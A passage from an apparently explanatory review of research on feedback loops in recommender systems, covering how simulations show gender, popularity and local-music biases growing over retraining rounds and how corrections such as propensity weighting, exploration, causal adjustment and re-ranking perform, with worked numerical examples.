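De Pasquale and colleagues warn that a recommender designed only for immediate engagement can leave lasting disparities of this kind, or lose the disadvantaged group altogether. But the example assumes that the groups' ratings don't help predict each other's tastes, which is rarely true. The simulations described below also keep the number of users fixed, so none tests the whole cycle.

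### Women's profiles on MovieLens

*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) simulated the loop with about a million MovieLens ratings of 3,706 films. The ratings came from 4,331 men, who supplied 75% of them, and 1,709 women. In each of 20 rounds, the system trained on the data and recommended a list of films to every user. The program then simulated each user choosing a film, more likely one near the top, and added it to the user's profile with a simulated rating.

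The researchers tested three algorithms: a nearest-neighbour method, BPR, and a list of the most popular films the user hadn't seen. The average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round under all three, most steeply under BPR.

To measure how far tastes on record had moved, the researchers worked out the share of each of 18 genres in a profile and compared the shares at different times, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

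divergence = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is a genre's share at the start and q its share later. If Ana's profile goes from half romance and half action to 40% and 60%, the divergence is 0.02. If it goes to 30% and 70%, the divergence is 0.09, so doubling the shift roughly quadruples the figure.

Men's and women's profiles became much more alike under every algorithm. Women's profiles moved towards the whole population's initial genre mix, which was mostly men's, while men's moved slightly away from it. Women's profiles also ended up further from their own starting point than men's did. Mansoury and colleagues call the convergence dramatic and the difference between the sexes significant, but they show both only as curves and give no numbers in the text.

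Their explanation is that men's ratings dominate the data, so the system tends to recommend films that men have rated. This is plausible, but the length of the profiles may also matter. On average, the men had rated 174 films and the women 144. If everyone adds one film per round, the 20 new films make up about 12% of an average woman's profile and 10% of an average man's. Since the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift, that difference alone could make the women's figure about 40% higher than the men's.

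The simulated users also had no tastes that could lead them to reject a recommendation, because they chose items by position in the list. The researchers point out that the drift is in the system's record of people's tastes, not in the tastes themselves. A real woman could skip the action films, but if she watched them because little else was on offer, the system's record of her tastes would become less accurate than its record of a man whose tastes matched the majority's.

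*Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues, 2021) found in a one-off test on music data that most of the algorithms tested intensified popularity bias for female users.

### Women among recommended musicians

*Break the Loop* (Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, 2021) began with interviews of nine musicians, seven of them men. The musicians mostly opposed steering listeners towards particular styles, but all agreed that platforms should promote women's music. Some wanted the change to be gradual, so that listeners wouldn't resent it and leave.

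The researchers then tested a matrix factorization method on listening records from Last.fm. Women made up 25.4% of the artists it recommended and 25.3% of the artists users had listened to, so by that measure the algorithm added no bias. The order within the lists looked much less equal. On average, 6.8 artists came before the first woman and only 0.6 before the first man, compared with 3.3 and 0.3 in random lists.

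The first woman can appear late on average even if the algorithm doesn't push women down each list. Suppose half of all listeners get lists with 45% women and the other half get lists with 5%, in random order. Women still make up 25% overall, but about ten artists come before the first woman on average, because the second group's lists contain so few women. The results for single tracks suggest that something like this happened. In those results, the first man also came much later than in random lists (after 4.7 tracks instead of 0.3), as one would expect if some people's lists were full of women and others' had hardly any.

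To simulate the feedback loop, the researchers had every user listen to all ten recommended artists, retrained the system, and repeated this 20 times. They moved each male artist down the list by a fixed number of places. A penalty of seven places raised women's share of recommendations by almost two percentage points but lowered ranking accuracy (NDCG) by 4.9% on average. A penalty of 20 places raised the share by more than six points and lowered accuracy by 15%. The recommendations needed less re-ranking in later rounds because the algorithm had started to recommend more women by itself.

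*It's Not You, It's Me* (Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, 2024) compared how re-ranking and users' choices affect the exposure of women artists. It combined several re-ranking methods with four rules for how simulated users choose from a list, and retrained the system five times. Re-ranking affected women's exposure far more than the choice rule did. Without re-ranking, the system under-recommended women, and exposure went to a smaller fraction of the women than of the men. Even the users designed to be biased were only 10% more likely to listen to men, so the result shows that mild user bias matters little, but not what strong bias would do.

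Data from Spotify give a more favourable picture of recommendations. Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer (2020), in *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming*, found that women and mixed groups accounted for 23.6% of streams from recommendations and 21.8% of streams listeners chose themselves. In a separate sample of 200,000 American subscribers, people who heard more women in recommended playlists also chose more women on their own. *It's Not You, It's Me* cites this as evidence that recommending more women led listeners to choose more. However, Epps-Darling and colleagues say their results are not causal. A system that had correctly learned who likes women's music would produce the same pattern.

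These studies provide almost no evidence about musicians who are neither men nor women. *Break the Loop* used only two gender categories. The 2024 study included nonbinary artists in its simulation but had only 950 of them among 436,789 artists, too few to analyse. The Spotify data grouped nonbinary artists with artists of unknown gender.

### Equal exposure and unequal networks

On a professional or social network, the system recommends people, and a recommendation can lead to a friendship or a job. Akpinar and her co-authors, three of whom worked at LinkedIn at the time, simulated such a network with 1,000 members, 65% in a majority group and 35% in a minority. Majority members began with about 30% more connections on average. The system suggested 20 people at a time. Two members were more likely to connect if they had similar traits and shared contacts, and if the one receiving the suggestions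 already had a large network.

Without any correction, majority members had 60% more connections than minority members after 2,500 steps. Requiring every recommendation list to give both groups the same average exposure cut the majority's share of exposure from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its share of the members. The gap in connections still widened, but more slowly.

A second rule accounted for how likely each suggestion was to succeed, so that members of both groups would gain connections at the same rate from being recommended. It met that target almost exactly, with 65.4% of successful suggestions going to majority members. But the majority still gained 68.7% of all new connections, counting both people in each pair.

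The difference comes from the people who *receive* the suggestions. Every connection involves two people, so the figures imply that about 72% of those who accepted a suggestion were majority members. They had larger networks, so in the simulation they saw suggestions more often and accepted more of them. Neither rule changed this, because both controlled only who appeared in each list. On average, minority members ended up with just 2.1 more connections under the first rule than with no rule, and 2.6 more under the second.

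In a simplified mathematical model, Akpinar and her co-authors prove that a correction can keep average network sizes equal if it changes as the network changes. The proof covers only the people being recommended, so a real network would also need some way to help the minority as recipients of recommendations.

How badly fixed rules fail in the simulation depends on assuming that well-connected people use suggestions more. The researchers acknowledge that someone with a very large network might stop looking for new contacts and wait for invitations. The gap would then grow more slowly. Still, the simulation shows how a platform could report fair exposure every month while the outcome that matters to its members became less equal.

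### Local music and American music

Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Oh, Behave!*, studied whether feedback loops displace music from listeners' own countries. They used Last.fm records of about 12,000 users and 100,000 tracks from 2018 and 2019. In each of 100 rounds, every user added one track from a top-ten list to their profile and the system retrained. At the start, 18% of the music in an average profile was local. The table compares the recommendations in the last round with those original profiles:

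| Algorithm | Share of local music | Share of American music |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular tracks | −47.5% | +15.6% |
| NeuMF (neural network) | −39.7% | +17.0% |
| MultiVAE (neural network) | −21.2% | +7.5% |
| BPR | −6.6% | +3.5% |
| LightGCN (network of users and tracks) | −3.5% | +0.5% |
| ItemKNN (nearest neighbours) | +0.4% | +4.8% |

These are relative changes, so NeuMF reduced local music from 18% of recommendations to about 11%. LightGCN's changes were small enough to be due to chance.

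Under ItemKNN, the share of local music rose by 28.5% in Polish users' profiles and fell by 15% in British ones, so its apparently good average for local music combines opposite changes. Excluding the popularity list, ItemKNN moved individual profiles furthest from their original mix of local, American and other music, yet it preserved each user's mix of popular and obscure tracks better than any other algorithm. A platform that corrects popularity bias may therefore still fail to protect local music.

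Effects varied widely between countries. Under NeuMF, the share of local music in profiles fell by 47% for Polish users and 35% for Finnish ones, but by only 3% for Americans. Lesota and colleagues conclude that listeners from countries with less data are more likely to get recommendations that don't match their tastes. Their results only partly support this, because Canada, Australia, Norway and the Netherlands also had few users, yet their listeners' profiles changed relatively little overall, perhaps because they already played a lot of American music. Music from third countries often replaced local music, so American dominance doesn't fully explain the loss.

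The study labels each track by the area its artist is mainly associated with, which may differ from the song's language or culture. Its simulated users also never found music on their own, which probably exaggerated the decline.

### Children and books

Children supply little data, and their tastes change quickly. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, tested whether a simulation could predict what young people would listen to. They used the Last.fm histories of 1,262 users who were between 12 and 25 at the start, fitted a choice rule to each person's behaviour over six months, and simulated the next four years. They compared the genres of the artists each simulated user discovered with the genres of those the real person discovered in the same weeks.

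On a scale where 1 means an identical mix of genres, the match between real and simulated 13-year-olds was 0.68 in the first four weeks, 0.58 a year later and 0.50 by the age of 17. Alternative music fell from 17% to 13% of the real teenagers' new artists, but stayed at about 21% for the simulated teenagers. Only 42 users were 13 at the start, so these figures are rough. Real tastes changed more among younger users, and the simulation did not reproduce this difference.

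The match also declined for adults, at about the same rate. This weakens the evidence from the other fairness simulations, most of which use cruder rules for users' choices. They can still show how an algorithm treats two groups under the same assumptions, but their predictions of where real men, women or Finns would end up after many rounds are much less reliable.

A recommender that learns from a child's old plays could make the same mistake as the simulation and keep offering a 15-year-old the music she liked at 13. The study measured how well simulated choices matched real ones, not how well recommendations suited children, so it didn't test this possibility.

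Research on books has mostly measured fairness at a single point in time. Epps-Darling and colleagues summarise a 2018 study of author gender by Michael Ekstrand and co-workers, in which most algorithms reproduced the balance of male and female authors in each reader's history. The effect was much stronger when the algorithms learned from implicit feedback, such as clicks, than from ratings. This suggests that platforms which learn from clicks may be more likely to carry an existing imbalance into the next round of recommendations, but the study did not simulate that round.

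### Whether a system should match existing preferences

If a quarter of the artists Joe plays are women, one view is that about a quarter of the artists recommended to him should be women too. Researchers call such recommendations *calibrated*, and Lesota and colleagues assume that users prefer them. The main argument for calibration is that it respects what people choose. Groups can differ in taste for reasons other than unfair treatment, and equal shares for everyone would then serve some people badly, as equal predictions did in the film example. On Spotify, women and mixed groups accounted for about 40% of pop streams but only about 8% of metal streams, so giving a metal fan an equal balance would mean recommending a lot of music from outside the genre or from a small part of it.

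The opposing view is that existing preferences already reflect past exposure. The MovieLens field experiment showed how strongly exposure affects what people watch, and musicians had unequal exposure long before streaming. Epps-Darling and colleagues cite research on American country radio, where some decision-makers believed that playing more women would cost them advertising revenue. A system that matches the resulting tastes would prolong the effects of the stations' decisions. One of the musicians in *Break the Loop* said that every recommendation influences listeners somehow, so a platform has no neutral option.

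Listening records alone can't show whether a user's history reflects their taste or the songs they happened to come across. Suppose Joe likes songs by men and women equally but has come across three by men for every one by a woman, while Ben has come across equal numbers and likes three times as many of the men's. In both histories, 25% of the songs are by women, so a calibrated system would treat the two users identically, which would suit Ben but not Joe. A platform that recorded which songs it had shown them could tell them apart, because Joe likes the same share of the women's songs he is shown as of the men's.

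Better records would not resolve the harder case, in which Ben prefers male artists because he grew up hearing mostly men. An experiment that recommended more women to randomly chosen listeners could show whether tastes like his change over a few months, but not whether a platform ought to change them, or how far. In the Last.fm data used for *Break the Loop*, women were 23% of the artists and accounted for 25% of listening, while one of the musicians argued for 50% because women are half the population. Each figure is a possible target for a fair system. *It's Not You, It's Me* set 50% as the target for one of its re-ranking methods but expressly makes no claim about what the right balance would be.

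## Tests of ways to correct the bias

Researchers have tested ways to correct preference bias when a platform asks for ratings, when it stores them, when it trains on them, and when it decides what to recommend next. Some methods deal with missing ratings, and others deal with ratings that changed because users were shown a predicted rating. A method that fixes one of these problems may not fix the other.

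### Displays with a weaker pull

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, tested whether a different display would stop predicted ratings from pulling people's own ratings towards them. Participants rated jokes after seeing predictions that the researchers had raised by one star, lowered by one star or left alone. Each person saw the predictions in one of seven formats. The table shows how much higher the average rating drift was after a raised prediction than after a lowered one:

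| Display | Gap in stars |
|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Binary (one of two values) | 0.45 |

No display removed the bias. The gap was clearly smaller with graphics than with numbers, by about 0.27 stars. Making the prediction vaguer had no detectable effect.

The difference could matter more after retraining. The raised and lowered predictions were two stars apart, so the pull was about 0.40 stars per displayed star for the precise number and 0.24 for the graphics. In the earlier example of an algorithm that always overrates a sequel by half a star, anchoring eventually adds 0.33 stars to the error with the precise number and 0.16 with the graphics. A display that weakens the pull by 40% would therefore roughly halve the error that anchoring adds in the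 long run, if people respond to ordinary prediction errors as strongly as to the researchers' alterations.

A second experiment makes the advantage of graphics less certain. It varied both how people saw the predictions and how they gave their ratings. The gap was 0.70 stars when both were graphical and 0.79 when both were numerical, but only 0.49 to 0.55 when the formats differed. With altered predictions, then, matching formats clearly increased the bias, while the choice between graphics and numbers made no detectable difference. A site that switches from numbers to bars might reduce the bias only slightly if it also asks people to rate on a bar.

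Removing the rating altogether looks more effective, since ranked lists without ratings produced no detectable bias in the earlier experiments. Hiding it only on the page where people rate is probably not enough, because in the comedy study a number people saw before the episode still affected the ratings they gave afterwards.

### Working back to the honest rating

A new display does not correct ratings that are already in the database. In *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*, Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius found that a platform was unlikely to be able to remove the bias from these ratings using historical ratings alone. They also proposed and evaluated two methods that use additional information a platform can collect, but the abstract does not specify the information or the size of the improvement.

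The ratings alone are not enough to correct the bias, because different unbiased ratings can produce the same recorded rating. A recorded 3.35 could be an unbiased 3.35, an unbiased 3.0 raised by a prediction of four stars, or an unbiased 4.0 reduced by a lower prediction.

One obvious candidate for the extra information is the prediction each user saw. If ratings move a fraction *a* of the way towards the displayed prediction, then

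honest rating = (recorded rating − a × displayed prediction) / (1 − a)

With a recorded rating of 3.35, a displayed prediction of 4 and *a* = 0.35, the result is (3.35 − 1.4) / 0.65 = 3.0.

This calculation needs a good estimate of *a*, and the joke study suggests that people differ a lot in how closely they follow predictions. Suppose Joe's true pull is only 0.2. His honest three stars become 3.2, and correcting that rating with a pull of 0.35 gives 2.77. The corrected rating is 0.23 stars too low, which is a larger error than the original 0.20. A platform could estimate the average pull by hiding predictions from a small random share of users and comparing their ratings with everyone else's. Estimating it for each person would take far more data.

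### Giving rare ratings more weight

Selection and exposure bias call for a different correction, because here the recorded ratings may all be honest and the trouble lies in which ones are missing. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, adapted a method from medical statistics and survey research called *inverse propensity weighting*. It divides each recorded value by its propensity, the probability that it would be on record:

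estimated average = (1 / number of user-item pairs) × Σ (recorded value / propensity)

The sum covers only the recorded pairs. The value can be the rating or the error of a prediction, so the same formula can be used to train and test a model.

Suppose 100 users have an opinion of a film. Half would give it four stars and half would give it two, so the true average is 3.0. People who like the film are more likely to watch and rate it:

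| | Would give 4 stars | Would give 2 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 | 50 |
| Propensity | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ratings on record | 40 | 10 |
| Weight of each rating | 1.25 | 5 |

The plain average of the 50 recorded ratings is (160 + 20) / 50 = 3.6. The weighted average is (40 × 4 × 1.25 + 10 × 2 × 5) / 100 = 3.0, which is the true value. Each recorded low rating counts for itself and four low ratings that were not recorded. The method works for any pattern of missing ratings because a rating with propensity p enters the sum with probability p and counts 1/p times when it does, so on average it counts once.

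If anchoring adds 0.35 stars to every rating, the weighted average becomes (40 × 4.35 × 1.25 + 10 × 2.35 × 5) / 100 = 3.35. The method corrects the mix of users but leaves the 0.35-star error in their ratings.

Weighting can still reduce anchoring indirectly when selection bias caused the wrong prediction. Suppose the service displays the uncorrected average of 3.6 and everyone's rating moves 35% of the way towards it. The four-star users now report 3.86 and the two-star users 2.56. The plain average of the recorded ratings is again 3.6, so the displayed prediction appears correct. The weighted average is 3.21. If the service displays that to the next group of similar viewers and weights their ratings too, it gets 3.07, and repeating the process gives 3.03. The error shrinks because each round carries over only part of it and adds no new error. If the service deliberately added a star to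 every displayed prediction, weighting would not remove the effect.

### How well weighting worked

Schnabel and colleagues first showed that ordinary tests can pick the wrong model. They artificially completed a MovieLens ratings table so that they knew every "true" rating, then revealed about 5% of the ratings, with high ratings more likely to appear. One set of predictions gave five stars to some films whose true rating was one, and another gave five stars to the same number of films whose true rating was four. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, but on the revealed ratings they appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked better. Weighting recovered the true figures almost exactly.

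They then trained matrix factorization on real data and tested it on randomly chosen items. On the Yahoo songs, weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. On a new dataset, in which 290 online workers rated coats in a simulated shop, the error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093.

Part of the difference may come from how the researchers estimated the propensities. For the coats, they used characteristics of the workers and the items. For Yahoo, they set aside 5% of the ratings of randomly chosen songs to estimate how common each star rating was. The weighted model therefore used data showing that people dislike most songs, while the unweighted model did not. Lowering all of the unweighted model's predictions would have removed much of its error, even without better information about who likes which song.

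More recent results fit this explanation. In *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), weighting left the ranking of randomly selected Yahoo songs essentially unchanged. Raising or lowering every predicted rating by the same amount doesn't change the order of the songs, so a method can greatly reduce rating error and still recommend the same ones.

### When a few ratings count for too much

The main drawback of weighting is *variance*, meaning that the estimate depends heavily on which ratings happen to be on record. Suppose the propensity of the two-star users in the example is 0.02 instead of 0.2. On average, only one of the 50 leaves a rating, and it has a weight of 50. If one does, the weighted average is 3.0. If none does, which happens 36% of the time, it is 2.0. If two do, it is 4.0. The estimate is right on average but often wrong by a full star, and an extra low rating raises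 it instead of lowering it.

Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of users fixes that last problem but adds a small bias. The three results become 3.0, 4.0 and 2.67. Schnabel and colleagues found that this version usually gave steadier estimates of rating error, though not of ranking quality.

Another remedy is *clipping*, which sets a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.1, the single low rating has a weight of 10 instead of 50, and the weighted average (divided by total weight) is 3.67. This is closer to the true average of 3.0 than the unweighted 3.95, but still well above it. Huang and colleagues describe clipping as a trade-off between bias and variance, with full correction at a minimum of 0 and none at a minimum of 1.

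Weighting can't correct the bias if the propensity is zero. If the service never shows Joe musicals and he never finds them himself, there are no ratings of musicals to weight.

The propensities may also be wrong. Most methods assume that they depend on only one factor, either how popular an item is or how much the user likes it. Huang and colleagues (2024) let propensities depend on both. This needs more data, and each combination of item and star value has few ratings, so they smoothed the estimates. In their simulations, the single-factor corrections worked only when the assumed factor dominated, while the combined correction worked throughout.

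Propensities also change as a system retrains, so a correction that worked at launch can stop working even if the code stays the same. In *It Is Different When Items Are Older*, Huang, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2021) criticise existing methods for treating selection bias as static. Suppose the recommender learns to show the film less often to people who would dislike it, and their propensity falls from 0.2 to 0.05. If the platform still used the old weights, it would get an average of about 3.6 after dividing by total weight, the same as the uncorrected average at the start.

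*Modeling Bias Evolution in Fashion Recommender Systems* (2025), which simulated online fashion shopping, also found that rebalancing the data and restraining the algorithm during training helped only partly. Assumptions built into the algorithm affected the results more than users' own biases did.

### Better on random items, worse on chosen ones

Researchers usually test these corrections on randomly chosen items. Kang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *BPL*, call this a *counterfactual* test, and they call a test on items that people came across in normal use a *factual* test. They report that methods that do better on counterfactual tests often do significantly worse on factual ones.

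In the film example, predicting 3.6 stars for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.64 on the ratings that normally reach the database, while predicting 3.0 gives an error of 1.00. Over all 100 users, the errors are 1.36 and 1.00. The uncorrected average of 3.6 is therefore more accurate for people who are likely to watch the film, but less accurate than the corrected average of 3.0 for people in general.

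Kang and colleagues estimated how closely each missing rating in the Yahoo data resembled the recorded ones. A common correction reduced errors for songs unlike the ones people had rated but increased them for similar songs. Their own method learns from an uncorrected model for missing ratings that resemble recorded ones, and relies more on its own most reliable predictions for the rest.

*ConAlign* tackles the same trade-off with two linked neural networks. One trains on ordinary behaviour and the other on responses to random items. The second produces the recommendations, but training pulls it towards the first wherever the first predicts better. The table gives the chance that each model ranks an item a user liked above one the same user didn't, where guessing would score 0.5:

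| Data | Model | Items from normal use | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coats | No correction | 0.675 | 0.665 |
| | Inverse propensity weighting | 0.675 | 0.674 |
| | ConAlign | 0.695 | 0.686 |
| Yahoo songs | No correction | 0.657 | 0.646 |
| | Inverse propensity weighting | 0.650 | 0.644 |
| | ConAlign | 0.654 | 0.684 |
| Kuaishou videos | No correction | 0.611 | 0.562 |
| | Inverse propensity weighting | 0.598 | 0.542 |
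| | ConAlign | 0.615 | 0.637 |

Weighting helped only on the coats and made both results worse on the videos. ConAlign's advantage on random items probably comes largely from its training data, which included half of the random-item ratings for the coats and songs. InterD, an older method that also uses such data, scored 0.679 on random Yahoo songs but took about 86 times as long to train. The link between the networks mainly helped performance in normal use. Without it, ConAlign scored almost the same on random songs but only 0.629 on songs from normal use.

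It is unclear how much a worse factual score should matter to a platform. The factual test rewards a model for predicting behaviour that earlier recommendations helped to produce. But people will choose films non-randomly even with a perfect recommender, and a model that predicts those choices badly will serve them badly. The counterfactual test can also be biased, because a displayed prediction can influence people's ratings even when the items are chosen at random.

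### Exploration on a live platform

Exploration collects ratings a platform would otherwise lack, while weighting can only change how much existing ratings count. When the platform chooses items at random, it also knows how likely each was to be shown and doesn't have to estimate it.

Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video platform where ConAlign runs, explores continuously. Each feed has a small fixed chance of receiving one video drawn at random from the whole candidate pool and placed at a random position. The platform stores the responses to these videos separately and trains on them as they arrive.

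In an invented example, a service with 10,000 films gives each of its 100,000 users ten recommendations a day and chooses 1% of the recommendations at random. If people like 30% of the normal recommendations and 5% of the random ones, the share they like overall falls only to 29.75%. But each film averages just one random showing a day, and if one showing in 50 leads to a rating, a film gets a rating from a random showing about every seven weeks. The random recommendations do users little harm, but they supply data slowly, particularly for a service with a large catalogue and a small audience.

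Zhang and colleagues tested ConAlign on 10% of Kuaishou's user traffic. Daily active users rose by 0.069% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 0.13%). The number of categories in which people showed a sustained interest over a week rose by 0.097%, and their viewing became slightly less concentrated. Total viewing time did not change detectably.

The researchers call the gains in retention practically significant, since such figures are hard to improve on a mature platform. But the effect is tiny as a remedy for narrowing interests. If the average user had ten such interests, an increase of 0.097% would mean one extra interest for about one user in a hundred. The test compared two models, so it doesn't show what the random videos did to people's tastes. If the comparison model also learned from ConAlign's users, the test may have missed part of the long-run effect.

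### Correcting for the system's own choices

A platform could break the feedback loop completely by recommending everything at random, but few people would want to use it. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) proposes causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL), a way to train a model as if its data came from random recommendations.

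One way to correct the bias is to weight each rating by the inverse of the probability that the system would recommend that item at the time. The platform can calculate this probability because past ratings affect future recommendations only through the system's current estimate of each user's tastes, which the platform has. Suppose the system had a 50% chance of showing Joe a certain war film and a 1% chance of showing him a certain musical. If it showed him both, his rating of the musical would count 50 times as much as his rating of the war film.

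Many services never recommend the same film twice to the same user. Once a user has seen a film, the probability of recommending it to them again is zero, and plain weighting no longer works. CAFL then uses the user's earlier rating in place of the one they would give later.

This works under fairly strict conditions. Joe's response to a film must stay the same over time, although Krauth and colleagues suggest extending the underlying model to changing tastes. Recommending one film must not affect his rating of another at the same moment. Every film must have had some chance of being recommended to him at some point, so a system that always shows its ten highest-scoring films would still need some exploration.

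CAFL doesn't correct preference pollution either. Its causal diagram assumes that the system's predictions affect the recorded ratings only by determining what the system recommends. When users see a predicted rating and shift their own rating toward it, the prediction also affects the rating directly, and CAFL's weights don't correct for that effect.

Krauth and colleagues tested the method only in simulations. In a benchmark with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the mean squared error was 2.001 without correction, 1.896 with the best earlier method and 1.818 with CAFL. However, the benchmark was fairly favorable to weighting. Each of a user's top 100 items was only ten times as likely to be recommended as any other item, so about 47% of the recommendations came from outside the top 100, and no weight could be more than about ten times another. A real service that explores far less would have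 much more uneven weights, and the variance problem would return.

The results for similarity between users were mixed. In a simulation based on MovieLens, the feedback loop made users' recommendations more alike, and CAFL reduced the effect. In a version of the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, CAFL made recommendations more alike than they were without correction, as did training on randomly chosen data, which has no feedback loop. Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback can sometimes reduce similarity, and that an algorithm's built-in assumptions or the amount of data may matter more. A platform that breaks the loop therefore can't assume its recommendations will become more varied.

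### Re-ranking the final list

A platform can also reorder the recommendations just before users see them, without changing the data or the model. Holzleitner and colleagues tested whether the benefits of reordering last. They simulated eight algorithms, from nearest neighbours to neural networks, plus a list of the most popular items. They used four datasets: two sizes of MovieLens, music from Amazon, and the review site Epinions. In each of about 50 rounds, every user picked one item from a list of 30, and the system retrained.

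Without re-ranking, consumption became more concentrated under every algorithm, except for one neural network on the smaller MovieLens dataset. The recommended items also gained popularity much faster than the added ratings alone would explain; on Epinions, random recommendations would have added about one rating per item in each round. Some of the most accurate algorithms recommended fewer and fewer different items, while the neural networks generally covered more of the catalogue.

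The researchers then added two re-ranking methods. *xQuAD* divides the catalogue into a "short head", the most popular items that together account for 80% of interactions, and a "long tail", the rest. It then moves long-tail items up the list. *Calibration* reorders the list to bring it closer to the mix of popular and obscure items in each user's own history. In both methods, a weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the adjustment counts relative to predicted relevance.

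On the larger MovieLens dataset, both methods reduced popularity bias throughout the simulation, but a notable effect required weights of 0.6 or 0.8. A simplified example shows why low weights may do little. Suppose a hit has a predicted relevance of 0.9 and an obscure film 0.2, and only the obscure film gets a bonus, of 1. With a weight of 0.4, the hit scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the obscure film 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.52, so the order stays the same. With a weight of 0.6, the scores are 0.36 and 0.68. At that weight, the bonus counts for more than the predicted relevance, and users may get films they don't want. The paper plots accuracy over time only for the algorithms without re-ranking, so it doesn't show how much the high weights reduced relevance.

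On Epinions, where the data is sparser, even high weights sometimes had little effect. xQuAD often worked better than Calibration, and combining xQuAD with one of the neural networks treated popular and obscure items most equally on both datasets. With BPR, which strongly favoured popular items, fairness on Epinions could get worse over time, and re-ranking did not always help.

The feedback loop, as well as sparse data, may have contributed to the weak results. MovieLens users started with 96 interactions on average and Epinions users with 35. After 50 rounds, simulated choices made up about a third of the MovieLens data but nearly 60% of the Epinions data, so the loop had a much stronger influence on the Epinions data.

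The benefits lasted while the system kept re-ranking every list. The simulation never switched the re-ranking off, so it can't show whether the model had learned to recommend obscure items without it, as happened with women artists in *Break the Loop*. The simulated users also picked at random from the list. A real listener could skip every unfamiliar song that xQuAD moved up, which would soon give the system new evidence that she prefers hits.

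The simulation also does not test preference pollution. Its users gave ratings close to four stars regardless of what the system predicted, so displayed predictions could not influence their ratings. On a service that displays predictions, re-ranking might increase pollution. It sends more people to films with few ratings, whose predictions tend to be the least accurate, and these people's ratings would then shift towards those inaccurate predictions.
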